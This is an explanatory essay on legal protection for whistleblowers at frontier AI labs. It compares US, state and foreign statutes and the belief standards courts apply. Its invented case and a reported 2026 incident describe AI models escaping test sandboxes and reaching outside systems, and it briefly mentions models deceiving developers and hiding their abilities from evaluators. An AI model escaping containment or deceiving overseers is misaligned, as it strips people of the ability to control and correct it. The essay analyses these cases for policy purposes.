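# How much evidence AI lab whistleblowers should need to be legally protected

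## Whistleblower law and the people who work at AI labs

A whistleblower is someone, usually an employee, who reports danger or wrongdoing inside an organisation to a person or body that can do something about it. In most of the United States, an employer may dismiss a worker for nearly any reason, and an employee who gives internal information to outsiders may also be breaking a contract. Whistleblower laws limit employers' power to dismiss workers and enforce such contracts by making it unlawful to punish an employee for certain disclosures. An employee who is punished anyway can bring a legal claim and seek remedies such as getting the job back. A report that meets the law's conditions is called a *protected disclosure*. If it fails even one condition, the employee has roughly the same protection as if the law didn't exist, however true or important the report is.

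Whistleblower protection comes with conditions because it can also do harm. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, support new protections for AI workers but concede that too broad a law might let a disgruntled employee give technical secrets to a competitor with impunity. A false alarm can also delay a product or waste a month of an investigator's time. How demanding the conditions should be is an old question, but it is harder to answer for staff at frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, because their evidence of danger is often a test result that outsiders cannot see and that competent people can interpret differently.

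### The elements of a claim

Three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (AWPA) in May 2025. The bill is not law, but its ten pages contain every element of a retaliation claim, so it is a good example. An employee who sues has to establish all of them, so the employer wins by defeating any one.

A whistleblower must first be a covered person, which under the AWPA means a current or former employee or independent contractor. Covering contractors matters because AI companies often use them for safety evaluations and for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes. The bill doesn't protect unpaid outside testers, because it covers only people a company pays. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) consider this a serious gap in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection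 Right On Its First Try*, because a lab can revoke such a tester's access.

Her disclosure must then concern one of the three subjects the AWPA covers: a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology; a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI; or an employer's failure to respond properly when AI poses a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to public health or safety. Because the third subject is the failure to respond, a company that has responded, or says it has, can contest the claim at this stage.

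The bill's standard for belief is fairly lenient. It is enough that the employee "reasonably believes" the conduct falls under one of the three headings, so she can still be protected if she makes an honest mistake.

To be protected under the AWPA, a whistleblower must also report to a recipient it lists. She may go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. Within the company, she may tell a supervisor, or a colleague who she reasonably believes has authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or watchdog groups.

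Next, the employer must have punished her. The bill covers discharge, demotion, suspension, threats, blacklisting, harassment and any other discrimination in the terms of her work, even after the job ends. It does not mention cancelling company shares.

The last question is whether the disclosure caused the punishment. This can be hard to show, because few employers write down that they are dismissing someone for complaining. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company attributed the dismissal to an unrelated complaint about her conduct, which she denies. An outsider cannot tell from those facts alone which account is right, so the law needs a rule about who must prove what. For complaints to the Department of Labor, the AWPA uses the rule from the federal aviation whistleblower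 statute. The employee must show that her disclosure was a *contributing factor*, meaning that it played any part in the decision. The employer must then show by *clear and convincing evidence* (more than "more likely than not", less than "beyond reasonable doubt") that it would have made the same decision without the disclosure.

An employee who establishes all this is reinstated with her old seniority and receives twice her lost pay with interest, plus compensation that includes her legal costs. She must first file a complaint with the Department of Labor. If the department has not made a final decision after 180 days, she may take the case to federal court, where she can have a jury trial.

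### The four thresholds

The covered person and the punishment are questions of scope. No amount of evidence brings in somebody whom the statute leaves out. The remaining elements all bear on how much an employee must have before the law is on her side, and people who argue about "the evidentiary threshold" for whistleblowers may mean any of them. A legislature can set each one separately:

- The **belief standard** is how well founded her belief in what she reports must be.
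- The **danger threshold** is how serious, likely and specific the harm must be, or which law the employer must have broken.
- The **recipient** is whom she tells. It belongs here because some laws ask for more from an employee who goes to a newspaper than from one who goes to her manager.
- **Proof of retaliation** is what she must show afterwards, and it concerns her employer's motives rather than the danger she reported.

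A lenient belief standard does not make up for a strict danger threshold. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, has a belief standard, "reasonable cause to believe", that LawAI regards as friendly to whistleblowers. But LawAI worries that the law's danger threshold, a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, is so hard to calculate that people with something to report will keep quiet. An employee needs reasonable grounds for thinking that the risk is of the size and kind the statute describes, so a reasonable belief that something is wrong is not enough. Each condition a legislature adds to the danger threshold is another thing the employee must have evidence about.

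### Harm that breaks no law

The United States has no general whistleblower statute for private employers. Congress has legislated industry by industry, often after a disaster. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act followed the 2008 financial crisis. Federal law protects railroad workers who report hazardous safety conditions. It also protects federal employees who report a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if no one has broken a law. Staff at AI companies belong to neither group. They can use the financial statutes if they see a fraud on investors, but otherwise they depend mainly on state laws, most of which protect only reports of illegal conduct.

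Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint publicly in June 2024, in an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". A few weeks earlier, news had broken that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign sweeping non-disparagement agreements. The signatories objected to such agreements, but also to a gap in the law that changing their contracts would not have fixed. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated".

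Bullock and Arnold illustrate the point with a hypothetical. A company trains a model that beats its rivals. A routine internal evaluation finds that users could, with some effort, get the model to plan and carry out cyberattacks that would do tens of millions of dollars of damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and misdescribes the test results in public. Before any disaster, nobody can be confident that the company has broken the law, though an enterprising prosecutor might find a broad criminal statute that fits after one. An employee who took the results to a government agency at that stage could not be confident of any remedy if the company then fired her.

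That was a fair account of the law in mid-2025. Since then, SB 53 has made it unlawful for the largest developers to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the company's public statement might now be illegal if the danger was big enough, and of the right type, to count as catastrophic. A legislature can close the gap in two ways. It can protect reports of danger directly, or it can impose duties of honesty and incident reporting on companies, as SB 53 does, so that concealing a danger breaks the law and older whistleblower statutes apply. The second approach lets courts check whether a company breached a specific duty, whereas a "danger" clause requires them to judge a technical forecast. But it helps only with dangers covered by such a duty, and the signatories of 2024 were worried about those that weren't.

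### The laws in force and the bills in Congress

| Law or bill | Who could claim | Covers dangers that break no law? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | No | In force |
| California SB 53 | Employees with responsibility for serious safety risks | Yes, if catastrophic | In force |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees and contractors | Yes | In force |
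| EU whistleblower directive, through the AI Act | Employees, contractors and others with a working relationship | No | In force |
| AWPA | Employees and contractors | Yes | Pending |
| AWPA text as a defence bill amendment | Employees and contractors | Yes | Proposed June 2026; adoption unconfirmed |
| Great American AI Act | Employees and contractors | No | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | No whistleblower clause | No | Introduced July 2026 |

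Most of the large American labs are in California, so California's two laws currently provide most of the legal protection for whistleblowers there. The general one, Section 1102.5, protects an employee in any industry who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law, either to a government agency or to someone in the company with authority over her or over the problem. It does not cover contractors.

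SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. It puts heavier duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. That list is almost certainly too short now, after a year of bigger training runs.

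The Act's transparency rules are binding law, so any employee can use section 1102.5 to report a breach of them, such as a large developer not following its own published safety framework, or a developer not telling the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days (24 hours where death or serious injury is imminent). A second, narrower protection covers catastrophic risks that involve no breach of law, but only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents can claim it. Nobody yet knows how many people that is, and a court may have to decide. The phrase could cover only a few members of the safety team, or it could include everyone with some responsibility for information security, because theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can be a critical safety incident.

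The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious deterrent, because she can win damages and an injunction, and the Act shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer.

New York's general whistleblower statute is broader than California's in the two respects that matter most here. It covers contractors, and it protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, a phrase LawAI reads as including significant harm to even one person. An engineer in a lab's Manhattan office may therefore be better protected than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco.

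The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, starting in August 2026. The directive also protects whistleblowers' relatives, which California law does not. LawAI thinks this omission is a real loss in the Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

No federal law yet protects AI workers specifically. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA) would, and it has been introduced as S. 1792 in the Senate and H.R. 3460 in the House. Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*, an article for the National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for the bill, describes both versions as still pending. They will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

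That deadline explains the interest in a second way to pass the proposal. In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues call this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They also say the amendment added contractors, but the AWPA as introduced already covers them. By mid-October the House had passed its defence bill and the Senate's version had cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the separate spending bill, refers to the measure by a bill number, S. 4784, not as an enacted law. It is unconfirmed whether either chamber adopted the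 Grassley–Coons text, which can protect whistleblowers only once it is signed into law.

Some of the AWPA's supporters want it to cover more. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises lab employees, proposes adding breaches of state AI law to the subjects covered, on the ground that California, New York, Colorado and Illinois are regulating faster than Congress. It would also protect workers who help a colleague make a disclosure or who refuse an order they reasonably believe would require them to break the law.

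The Great American AI Act is a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. Its section 113 would protect employees and contractors, with the AWPA's remedies of reinstatement and double back pay, but it would cover a much narrower range of reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary* mentions only violations of federal AI law, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) gives the draft's definition of an "AI violation" as a breach of federal law or regulations. The draft omits the AWPA's clause on dangers. It would create new federal duties on safety frameworks and incident reports, so workers could report more conduct as illegal than they can today, but it would not protect reports of dangers outside those duties, which is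 the gap the 2024 signatories identified.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned part of that draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill omits the draft's whistleblower section, and none of the nine sections in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) deals with retaliation. Obernolte also sponsors the House version of the AWPA, so he may expect the protections to advance in a separate bill. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists the bill's referral to two House committees on July 23 and nothing after that. In August, one co-sponsor, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee vote in September, with new language on containing models, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language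 to FRONTIER Act*.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has no clause about whistleblowers, but it matters to them. It would set up a confidential channel through which any member of the public, and so presumably any employee, could report a critical safety incident to a new official in the Commerce Department. The official would have to review reports from developers but could choose whether to review those from the public. The bill would not stop a company from dismissing an employee it identified as the source of a report.

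It would also stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting, and Trahan's summary names SB 53 as a target. Laws of general application would survive, including section 1102.5. That section covers breaches of federal as well as state law, so a Californian could still report a breach of the new federal duties. It is less clear whether SB 53's special protection for reports of catastrophic risk would survive. A ban on retaliation is not obviously a rule about transparency, auditing or incident reporting, but a company defending a lawsuit would have reason to argue that it is.

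Another U.S. House bill, a broad AI measure posted on Representative Ted Lieu's website, has a subtitle on AI whistleblower protection with its own anti-retaliation section.

### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at a frontier AI company runs a new model 200 times in a test environment that should have no connection to anything else. In 4 of those runs, the model reaches systems outside that environment. She tells her manager, who says that engineers have fixed the fault. She doubts this, and the model is due for release in nine days.

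Sayidali and colleagues recount a similar case from 2026, in which an OpenAI model undergoing cybersecurity evaluations broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluator's doubt is also reasonable. Four escapes in 200 runs is a rate of 2%. If the fix did nothing, there would still be about a 36% chance of seeing no escapes in 50 new runs (0.98^50), so neither she nor her manager could tell from a short retest whether the fix had worked.

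Her conversation with the manager may already count as a disclosure, since a supervisor is a permitted recipient under both California laws and the AWPA. It is harder to show that the subject of the conversation is covered. Nobody has been hurt, and most of the critical safety incidents listed in SB 53 involve harm that has already occurred. The one exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and a model can escape without deceiving anyone. So the company may have had no duty to report the four runs, and she may have no violation to disclose under section 1102.5. That could change if the company is a large developer whose published framework promises, for example, to resolve containment failures before release. Releasing the model with the fault unfixed would then break state law, and her protection would depend on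 how her employer had worded the framework.

As an evaluator, she very probably has the kind of responsibility SB 53 requires of someone reporting a catastrophic risk, but she would also need reasonable cause to believe that these four runs point to a danger on that scale. If she is a contractor, neither California law protects her unless a court finds that she is really an employee. New York's law could cover her either way if she works there. Under the AWPA, the dispute would instead be about whether the company had failed to respond appropriately, and its lawyers would first cite the manager's assurance that the fault is fixed.

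## How sure the employee must be

The evaluator in the invented case has four bad test runs, doubts her manager's assurance, and has no proof that the fault is still there. Whether that is enough to protect her depends on the belief standard in the law she relies on. Legislatures have used four main standards, which from loosest to strictest are good faith, reasonable grounds to suspect, reasonable belief, and proof that the allegation is true.

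### From honesty to proof

Federal law protects railroad workers who report "in good faith, a hazardous safety or security condition". An Illinois statute protects employees with a "good faith belief" that something at work poses a substantial and specific danger. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), which comments on that group's AI proposals, cites both as precedents for protecting reports of dangerous but lawful conduct.

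A "good faith" test requires only that the employee actually believed what she reported. The *USDOL/OALJ Reporter*, a digest of the U.S. Department of Labor's whistleblower decisions, describes the old test in environmental cases this way. Her own testimony may be enough to prove her belief, especially if she said the same thing at the time. The evaluator would pass easily, and so would a colleague who has never opened the test logs but is convinced that every model the company builds is dangerous. Some older laws also used the phrase to exclude people with bad motives. Britain's did until 2013, and tribunals there can still cut a whistleblower's compensation by up to a quarter if she acted in bad faith.

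Australia's Corporations Act adds an objective test, but it requires only suspicion, which is weaker than belief. Since 2019 it has protected a person with "reasonable grounds to suspect" that her information concerns "misconduct, or an improper state of affairs or circumstances" at a company. In *George v Rockett* (1990), a case about a search warrant, Australia's High Court explained that facts can justify suspecting something without justifying a belief in it. The country's corporate regulator advises that an allegation with nothing to support it will probably fail, though the employee need not prove what she alleges. Records of four escapes are good grounds for suspecting that the fault persists, so the evaluator would also meet this standard, as long as releasing a faulty model counts as an improper state of affairs. Her colleague would not meet it, having no grounds to offer.

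Reasonable belief is the most common standard. The AWPA and the statute for federal employees use "reasonably believes". California's section 1102.5 and SB 53 use "reasonable cause to believe", and the EU directive requires "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information was true at the time of reporting. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) treats some version of this condition as typical of state whistleblower laws. These standards differ less in practice than their wording suggests. California's courts, for instance, have described section 1102.5 as covering an employee's "reasonably based suspicions" of illegality, which sounds more like the Australian test. In general, an employee needs facts from which a person with her training could draw the same conclusion. The evaluator has a good case, but its strength depends on what else she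 knew and what she could easily have checked.

The strictest standard requires proof. New York's section 740 is broad now, but until January 2022 it protected an employee only if the practice she disclosed was actually "in violation of law". The state's highest court confirmed in *Bordell v. General Electric* (1996) that a reasonable belief was not enough. Under a rule like that, the evaluator would have to show that the company was breaking the law, using evidence stored on the company's servers. She would find out whether the law protected her only when a court ruled, long after she had to decide whether to speak.

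Federal criminal law still has a milder truth requirement. It punishes retaliation against people who give law enforcement "truthful information" about a possible federal offence. The information has to be true, but the employee can be wrong about what it implies. The evaluator could truthfully report that the model escaped four times and still be mistaken about the danger.

### The two halves of reasonable belief

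Courts divide reasonable belief into a subjective half and an objective half. The subjective half requires that the employee actually believed what she reported. Emails from the time help her, and a message to a friend saying the problem is trivial would hurt her badly. The objective half concerns the quality of her grounds. In *Sylvester v. Parexel International* (2011), the Administrative Review Board, the Labor Department's final appeal body, measured this by what a reasonable person would know "in the same factual circumstances with the same training and experience". The Board also said that an employee need not have explained her reasons to her employer. This is useful in a workplace where people raise alarms in two-line chat messages, because she doesn't lose protection for being brief if the facts behind her message were good.

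In the objective half, the choice between "could" and "would" can decide a case. The statute for federal employees requires that an observer could reasonably reach the employee's conclusion, while other formulas require that a reasonable person would have reached it. Suppose ten qualified evaluators look at the four runs, and four of the evaluators think the fix has failed. An employee who thinks so too clearly meets the "could" standard, but it is much harder to say that the employee meets the "would" standard.

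The AWPA uses only the phrase "reasonably believes", so courts must decide whether this means that a reasonable person would believe the same or only that one could. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide to good legislation, recommends protecting a belief if a reasonable individual with similar expertise "would believe the same". Most of its other recommendations favour whistleblowers, so Ganz and Koch may not have meant to choose the stricter word. A legislature that wants to protect people on the minority side of a genuine technical dispute should write "could believe" instead.

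### Federal employees and the disinterested observer

John White ran off-duty education programmes at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. In 1992 he told Air Force officials that new quality standards for colleges teaching on bases were too burdensome and would drive colleges away. His superiors lost confidence in him and moved him to a job outside education. White argued that he had disclosed "gross mismanagement", one of the types of disclosure the Whistleblower Protection Act protects. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases, agreed with him because he knew the subject and others in similar jobs shared his view.

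The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that then heard nearly all such cases, reversed that decision in *Lachance v. White* (1999). Its test, which still governs federal employees, is whether "a disinterested observer with knowledge of the essential facts" could reasonably conclude that the government's actions showed gross mismanagement. The essential facts are those the employee knew or could readily have found out. Agreement among colleagues is relevant but not decisive, and the Board has to examine the evidence itself. The court worried about managers' ability to manage, and wrote that the Act was "not a weapon in arguments over policy or a shield for insubordinate conduct".

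That much was demanding but workable. The court then added that any review must begin by presuming that officials act properly and lawfully, unless there is "irrefragable proof" to the contrary, meaning proof that is impossible to refute. Read literally, the ruling required an employee to prove wrongdoing beyond all argument to show that she had reasonably believed in it. The law it was interpreting asks only for reasonable belief, yet this burden is heavier than the proof standard in New York's old statute.

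The Board refused to apply the phrase when the case came back, and the Federal Circuit's *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004) confirmed that the Act requires no such proof. Congress then legislated to stop any court from reviving the requirement. The U.S. Congress' *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012* (2012) wrote the disinterested observer test into the statute and applied it to every category of disclosure, including dangers to public health or safety. It also let employees rebut any presumption in an official's favour with "substantial evidence". The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2012) explained in its report on the bill that this can be "somewhat less than a preponderance", and that federal employees had never had to prove misconduct to qualify for protection.

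By then few people disputed the observer test. The U.S. Department of Justice's *White v. Lachance*, a brief opposing further review of the 1999 ruling, had called the decision "plainly correct". The Senate committee harshly criticized the demand for irrefragable proof, but it thought the court had been right to require an objective test. It also wanted that test to be the main filter for frivolous claims, and complained that judges had been screening cases by narrowing what counted as a disclosure, for example by excluding reports made to the wrongdoer.

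### Fraud reports under Sarbanes-Oxley

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects a private-sector employee who reports conduct that she "reasonably believes" violates one of six listed categories of law, such as the wire fraud statute or the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In *Platone v. FLYi* (2006), the Administrative Review Board required the employee's report to relate "definitively and specifically" to one of the six. The Board took that phrase from nuclear safety cases, where courts had used it to limit a vague catch-all clause, which Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't have. The Board also compared the employee's complaint with the legal elements of securities fraud, which include intent, reliance by investors and financial loss. Several courts went on to require that whistleblowers' allegations at least approximate those elements. An employee with good evidence of falsified records could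 therefore lose because she hadn't described them in the terms of securities law.

The Board gave up this approach in *Sylvester*. According to the two employees' complaints, Theresa Neuschafer, a research nurse at the drug-testing company Parexel, noticed that the times of cognitive tests were missing from four trial subjects' charts. A colleague filled the gaps with the current time. Neuschafer and a manager, Kathy Sylvester, reported this as false clinical data. The study's coordinator told Neuschafer it was "no big deal", and Parexel dismissed both women within five months. A Labor Department judge threw out their claims, partly because they had never mentioned fraud or shareholders when they complained.

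The Administrative Review Board reinstated the claims. The women needed only a reasonable belief, even a mistaken one, that the conduct broke one of the listed laws. They did not have to show intent, reliance or loss. An employee can even report a violation that has not happened yet if she reasonably believes, based on facts she knows, that it is likely to happen.

Employers' lawyers disliked the decision. O'Brien and Keating, in *New SOX Decision Expands Scope of Protection to General Complaints*, wrote that it "dramatically broadens" the statute. An opinion in *Jeffrey Wiest v. Thomas Lynch*, a later Sarbanes-Oxley case, was more sarcastic. It said the Board had in effect responded "good enough" to complaints about drug-testing protocols that the employees now called securities fraud.

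Later cases suggest that the objective half still excludes many employees. The Second Circuit's *Nielsen v. AECOM Technology Corporation* (2014) followed *Sylvester* in dropping "definitively and specifically", but still ruled against the employee. Christian Nielsen, a fire engineering manager, had complained that a subordinate was failing to review fire safety designs and letting people mark them as approved. The company dismissed him, and he argued that the practice exposed the firm to financial risk and so amounted to potential fraud on shareholders. The court found that link too tenuous. Nielsen had not claimed that any federal rule required the reviews, that the designs posed a specific hazard, or that the lapse would have much effect on the company's business. The court also doubted whether the Board was right to let an employee's account depart so far from the elements of fraud.

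In 2023 a former Office Depot employee lost for a similar reason. A Labor Department judge, and then the Board, found that he had no objectively reasonable belief that fraud had occurred (Jim Hamilton Blog, 2023). The Eleventh Circuit let that result stand.

*Nielsen* shows why it is risky for engineers at AI companies to rely on the financial statutes. A lab employee may have excellent grounds for believing that a model is unsafe but very weak grounds for believing that its release defrauds investors.

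### Honest mistakes about the law

Britain's Employment Rights Act protects a disclosure that, in the worker's "reasonable belief", is in the public interest and "tends to show" a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to health or safety, or one of a few other wrongs. *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007) concerned a worker who got the law wrong. A lecturer heard from students that his predecessor had told Muslim students he wished for a September 11-style attack in London. The lecturer reported it, believing that the remarks were incitement to racial hatred. A tribunal rejected his claim because the remarks concerned religion, and inciting religious hatred was not yet a crime. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that a belief can be reasonable even if it is mistaken, including about whether the offence exists.

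American law is similar. In the 2004 *White* decision, the Federal Circuit noted that an employee can reasonably believe someone has broken a law even when it is debatable whether anyone has.

This matters more for AI than for most industries, because the statutes are new and courts have barely interpreted them. For instance, it is unclear whether SB 53 required the company to report the evaluator's four runs. If an employee lost protection whenever a court later preferred another reading, she would bear the risk of the legislature's poor drafting. Under *Babula* and *White*, the employer bears that risk as long as her reading was sensible.

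### Experts and laypeople

An expert can face a stricter test than a layperson. The clearest example is *Korashi v Abertawe Bro Morgannwg University Local Health Board* (2011), a doctor's case decided by Britain's Employment Appeal Tribunal. The tribunal imagined a healthy young man who dies on the operating table during routine surgery for a sports injury. A lay observer might reasonably believe that someone had been negligent, but an experienced surgeon who knew the risks of the procedure and what had happened in the room might have no reasonable basis for that belief. Insiders' views deserve respect because insiders know more, and the tribunal took that knowledge into account when judging whether their beliefs were reasonable.

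American decisions also take an employee's experience and education into account. The 1999 *White* ruling cited an earlier case, *Haley v. Department of Treasury*, in which a bank examiner's experience helped defeat his claim that his belief was reasonable. *Sylvester* cited a case in which a court excused an employee with little education for relying on what her employer had told her, and remarked that a legal expert might have had to meet a higher standard.

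The test is the same for an expert as for a layperson, so calling it stricter is a little misleading. The expert applies it with more knowledge, which can help her. A layperson would not know what to make of four escapes in 200 runs, while an evaluator may know that a similar fault caused trouble before, or that fixes of this type often fail when the model finds another route. But she also knows the innocent explanations. The network the model reached might have been a decoy, or the test software might have logged an escape that never happened. An office manager who overhears that "the model got out" and reports it may have acted reasonably, but an evaluator who relied on the same remark when she could have opened the logs probably did not.

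An employee's expertise is also limited to particular subjects. The evaluator is an expert on model behaviour, a competent amateur on network security and a layperson on securities law. A court should not expect her to interpret a statute as a lawyer would just because she has the technical skill to read a log file.

This approach is easier to apply in medicine than in AI. The surgeon in *Korashi* can look up how often patients die in a given operation. Evaluators have no agreed escape rate above which a model is unfit for release, and Wilson and colleagues say that speaking up is risky partly because it is unclear what counts as "an actual safety concern". A court that compares the evaluator with "a reasonable evaluator" will therefore find a wide range of reasonable views. It should make the comparison with someone who has the same access and nine days until release. A company's expert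 witness who has spent six months studying the incident is no guide to what that person would have thought.

### When competent colleagues disagree

White eventually lost his case because reasonable experts could disagree about the policy he had criticised. By 2004 the question was whether the Air Force's education standards were gross mismanagement or just a policy he disliked. He pointed to 22 letters of complaint from 13 colleges and to a critical Air Force report from 1995. But at least 50 colleges took part in the programme, and the report's author accepted that reasonable education experts could disagree about it. The Federal Circuit held that a lawful policy is gross mismanagement only if the error is "not debatable among reasonable people".

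If that rule applied to AI safety, most disclosures would be unprotected, because some qualified person at the lab almost always thinks the model is fine. But the court confined the "not debatable" rule to policy disputes and exempted alleged breaches of law. Four years later, in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), it also exempted dangers to the public. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the U.S. Park Police, had told a *Washington Post* reporter and a congressional aide about the effects of her force's budget. The Board treated this as a debatable disagreement over policy. The Federal Circuit sent the case back because someone who objects to a policy may also be disclosing a danger that results from it. The Senate committee was uneasy about the rule even for mismanagement, fearing that judges would read it as requiring proof that the misconduct had happened.

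An AI law that borrows the federal phrase "substantial and specific danger" should therefore bring the more forgiving approach with it. The AWPA's version is less certain to do so because it covers the employer's failure to respond to the danger. A company's lawyers could argue that whether a response is adequate is a management judgment, much closer to White's complaint than to Chambers's. Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

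A manager's reassurance does not necessarily make an employee's concern unreasonable. In an aviation case reported by the U.S. Department of Labor, an employee refused to fly an aircraft whose passenger door had a faulty assist mechanism, although the rules allowed the airline to postpone the repair. The Board held that the employee's continuing concern was not made unreasonable by the employer's attempts to convince the employee that the aircraft was safe. The evaluator could cite that decision if the company relied on her manager's word that engineers had fixed the fault.

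Her position would be weaker if the manager had shown her a description of the fix, the code change and several hundred clean retests, because a reasonable evaluator would have to take these new facts into account. Colleagues' opinions should be judged by the evidence behind them. Just as White's belief could not become reasonable because his supporters shared it, hers cannot become unreasonable because many colleagues disagree, unless they have reasons she ought to have accepted.

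### When the lab controls the evidence

AI companies restrict internal access to model weights, security reports and some test results, often for good reasons, so an employee may see the alarming evidence but never the reassuring evidence. The federal test deals with this fairly by counting only facts that she knew or could readily have found out. Under the 2004 *White* decision, a disclosure justified by those facts stays protected even if the agency later produces information she could not reasonably have obtained. The same approach at a private lab would stop the company from defeating the evaluator's claim with a confidential security review she had never seen. It would also give the company a reason to show worried staff its evidence early, because it could not later rely on evidence it had withheld.

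"Readily ascertainable" does require the employee to do some checking. If she has the access and computing budget to run 150 more tests overnight but doesn't, the company can fairly say that she ignored facts within reach. If the fix had done nothing, all 150 runs would be clean only about 5% of the time (0.98^150), so she would have learned a good deal from running them. The company can't fairly make this argument if her manager has removed her access.

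It is harder to judge how sure she must be when she knows that something is missing. Suppose she has heard that the security team wrote a report on the four runs, and the company won't let her read it. A careful person would allow that the report might explain everything, but she may also notice that the company could quickly settle her doubts and has chosen not to. It seems right to expect her to ask for the report and to count a refusal in her favour. This rule would work badly when a lab has a real security reason to refuse, though even then someone with clearance could tell her what the report concluded and on what basis.

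Outside advice can help an employee a little. The AI Whistleblower Initiative runs a service called Third Opinion, which Ganz and Koch describe as a way for insiders to ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. An expert's reply might later help show that her concern was reasonable. But an expert who cannot see confidential material knows even less about the problem than she does and must rely on her description of it.

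### Belief is not a probability above one half

A belief can meet the objective half of the test without being more likely true than false, even though civil courts use that threshold to decide facts. Suppose two competent evaluators read the same logs, and one concludes that the fix has failed while the other concludes that it has worked. Each conclusion may be one that a reasonable evaluator could reach, but they can't both be more than 50% likely to be right, so the test can't require a probability above one half. The 2012 amendment fits this reading. If an employee can rebut the presumption that officials behaved properly with less than a preponderance of the evidence, it would be strange to require more than that for her belief.

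The subjective half makes things more complicated, because she does have to believe *something*. What she has to believe depends on the statute. Suppose that three in ten fixes of this kind fail. Before any retest, the evaluator should put the chance that the fault persists at 30%. If she then saw 50 clean runs, she should lower it to about 13.5%, because a failed fix would still produce 50 clean runs about 36% of the time:

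0.3 × 0.364 ÷ (0.3 × 0.364 + 0.7) ≈ 0.135

At both points, she thinks the fix has probably worked. But if it has failed, a model that escapes in 2% of runs would escape about 200 times in 10,000 similar runs. She can be quite sure that a 13.5% chance of that makes the release dangerous, and a competent colleague could agree. Under a law that protects reports of danger, her protection depends on this belief. She would be wise to report exactly that belief, and to write "there is a serious chance that the fix has failed" instead of "the fix has failed", because the first statement is true whatever the retests show later.

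Laws that cover only violations are stricter. *Sylvester* protects a report of a future violation only if the employee reasonably believes that the violation is likely to happen. British tribunals have read "likely" in their statute to mean more probable than not, and that statute uses the word for future dangers as well as future crimes. Even a lenient belief standard can therefore require her to believe that the chance of the event is above one half. Australia's suspicion standard is easier to meet here, because people can reasonably suspect things that they think are probably false.

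### Should the standard be stricter?

The best argument for a stricter standard is that judges can't easily check technical claims. Anyone can see what is wrong with writing a false time on a medical chart, but it takes expertise to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities during safety tests. A fluent engineer can make almost any worry about a frontier model sound plausible, and the company will find an equally qualified witness to say the opposite. If the employee only has to show that a reasonable expert could agree, nearly every claim will pass. Some capable researchers think that nobody can safely train more powerful models. Any of them could object to any release and later say that a bad performance review was retaliation. Government agencies may not be much help in sorting good reports from bad ones. Wilson and colleagues mention that these agencies are short of qualified technical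 staff, and Ganz and Koch want any agency that receives AI disclosures to have the expertise to evaluate them. On this view, an employee should need something that a non-expert can verify, such as a log, a result that others can reproduce, or the agreement of a second qualified person.

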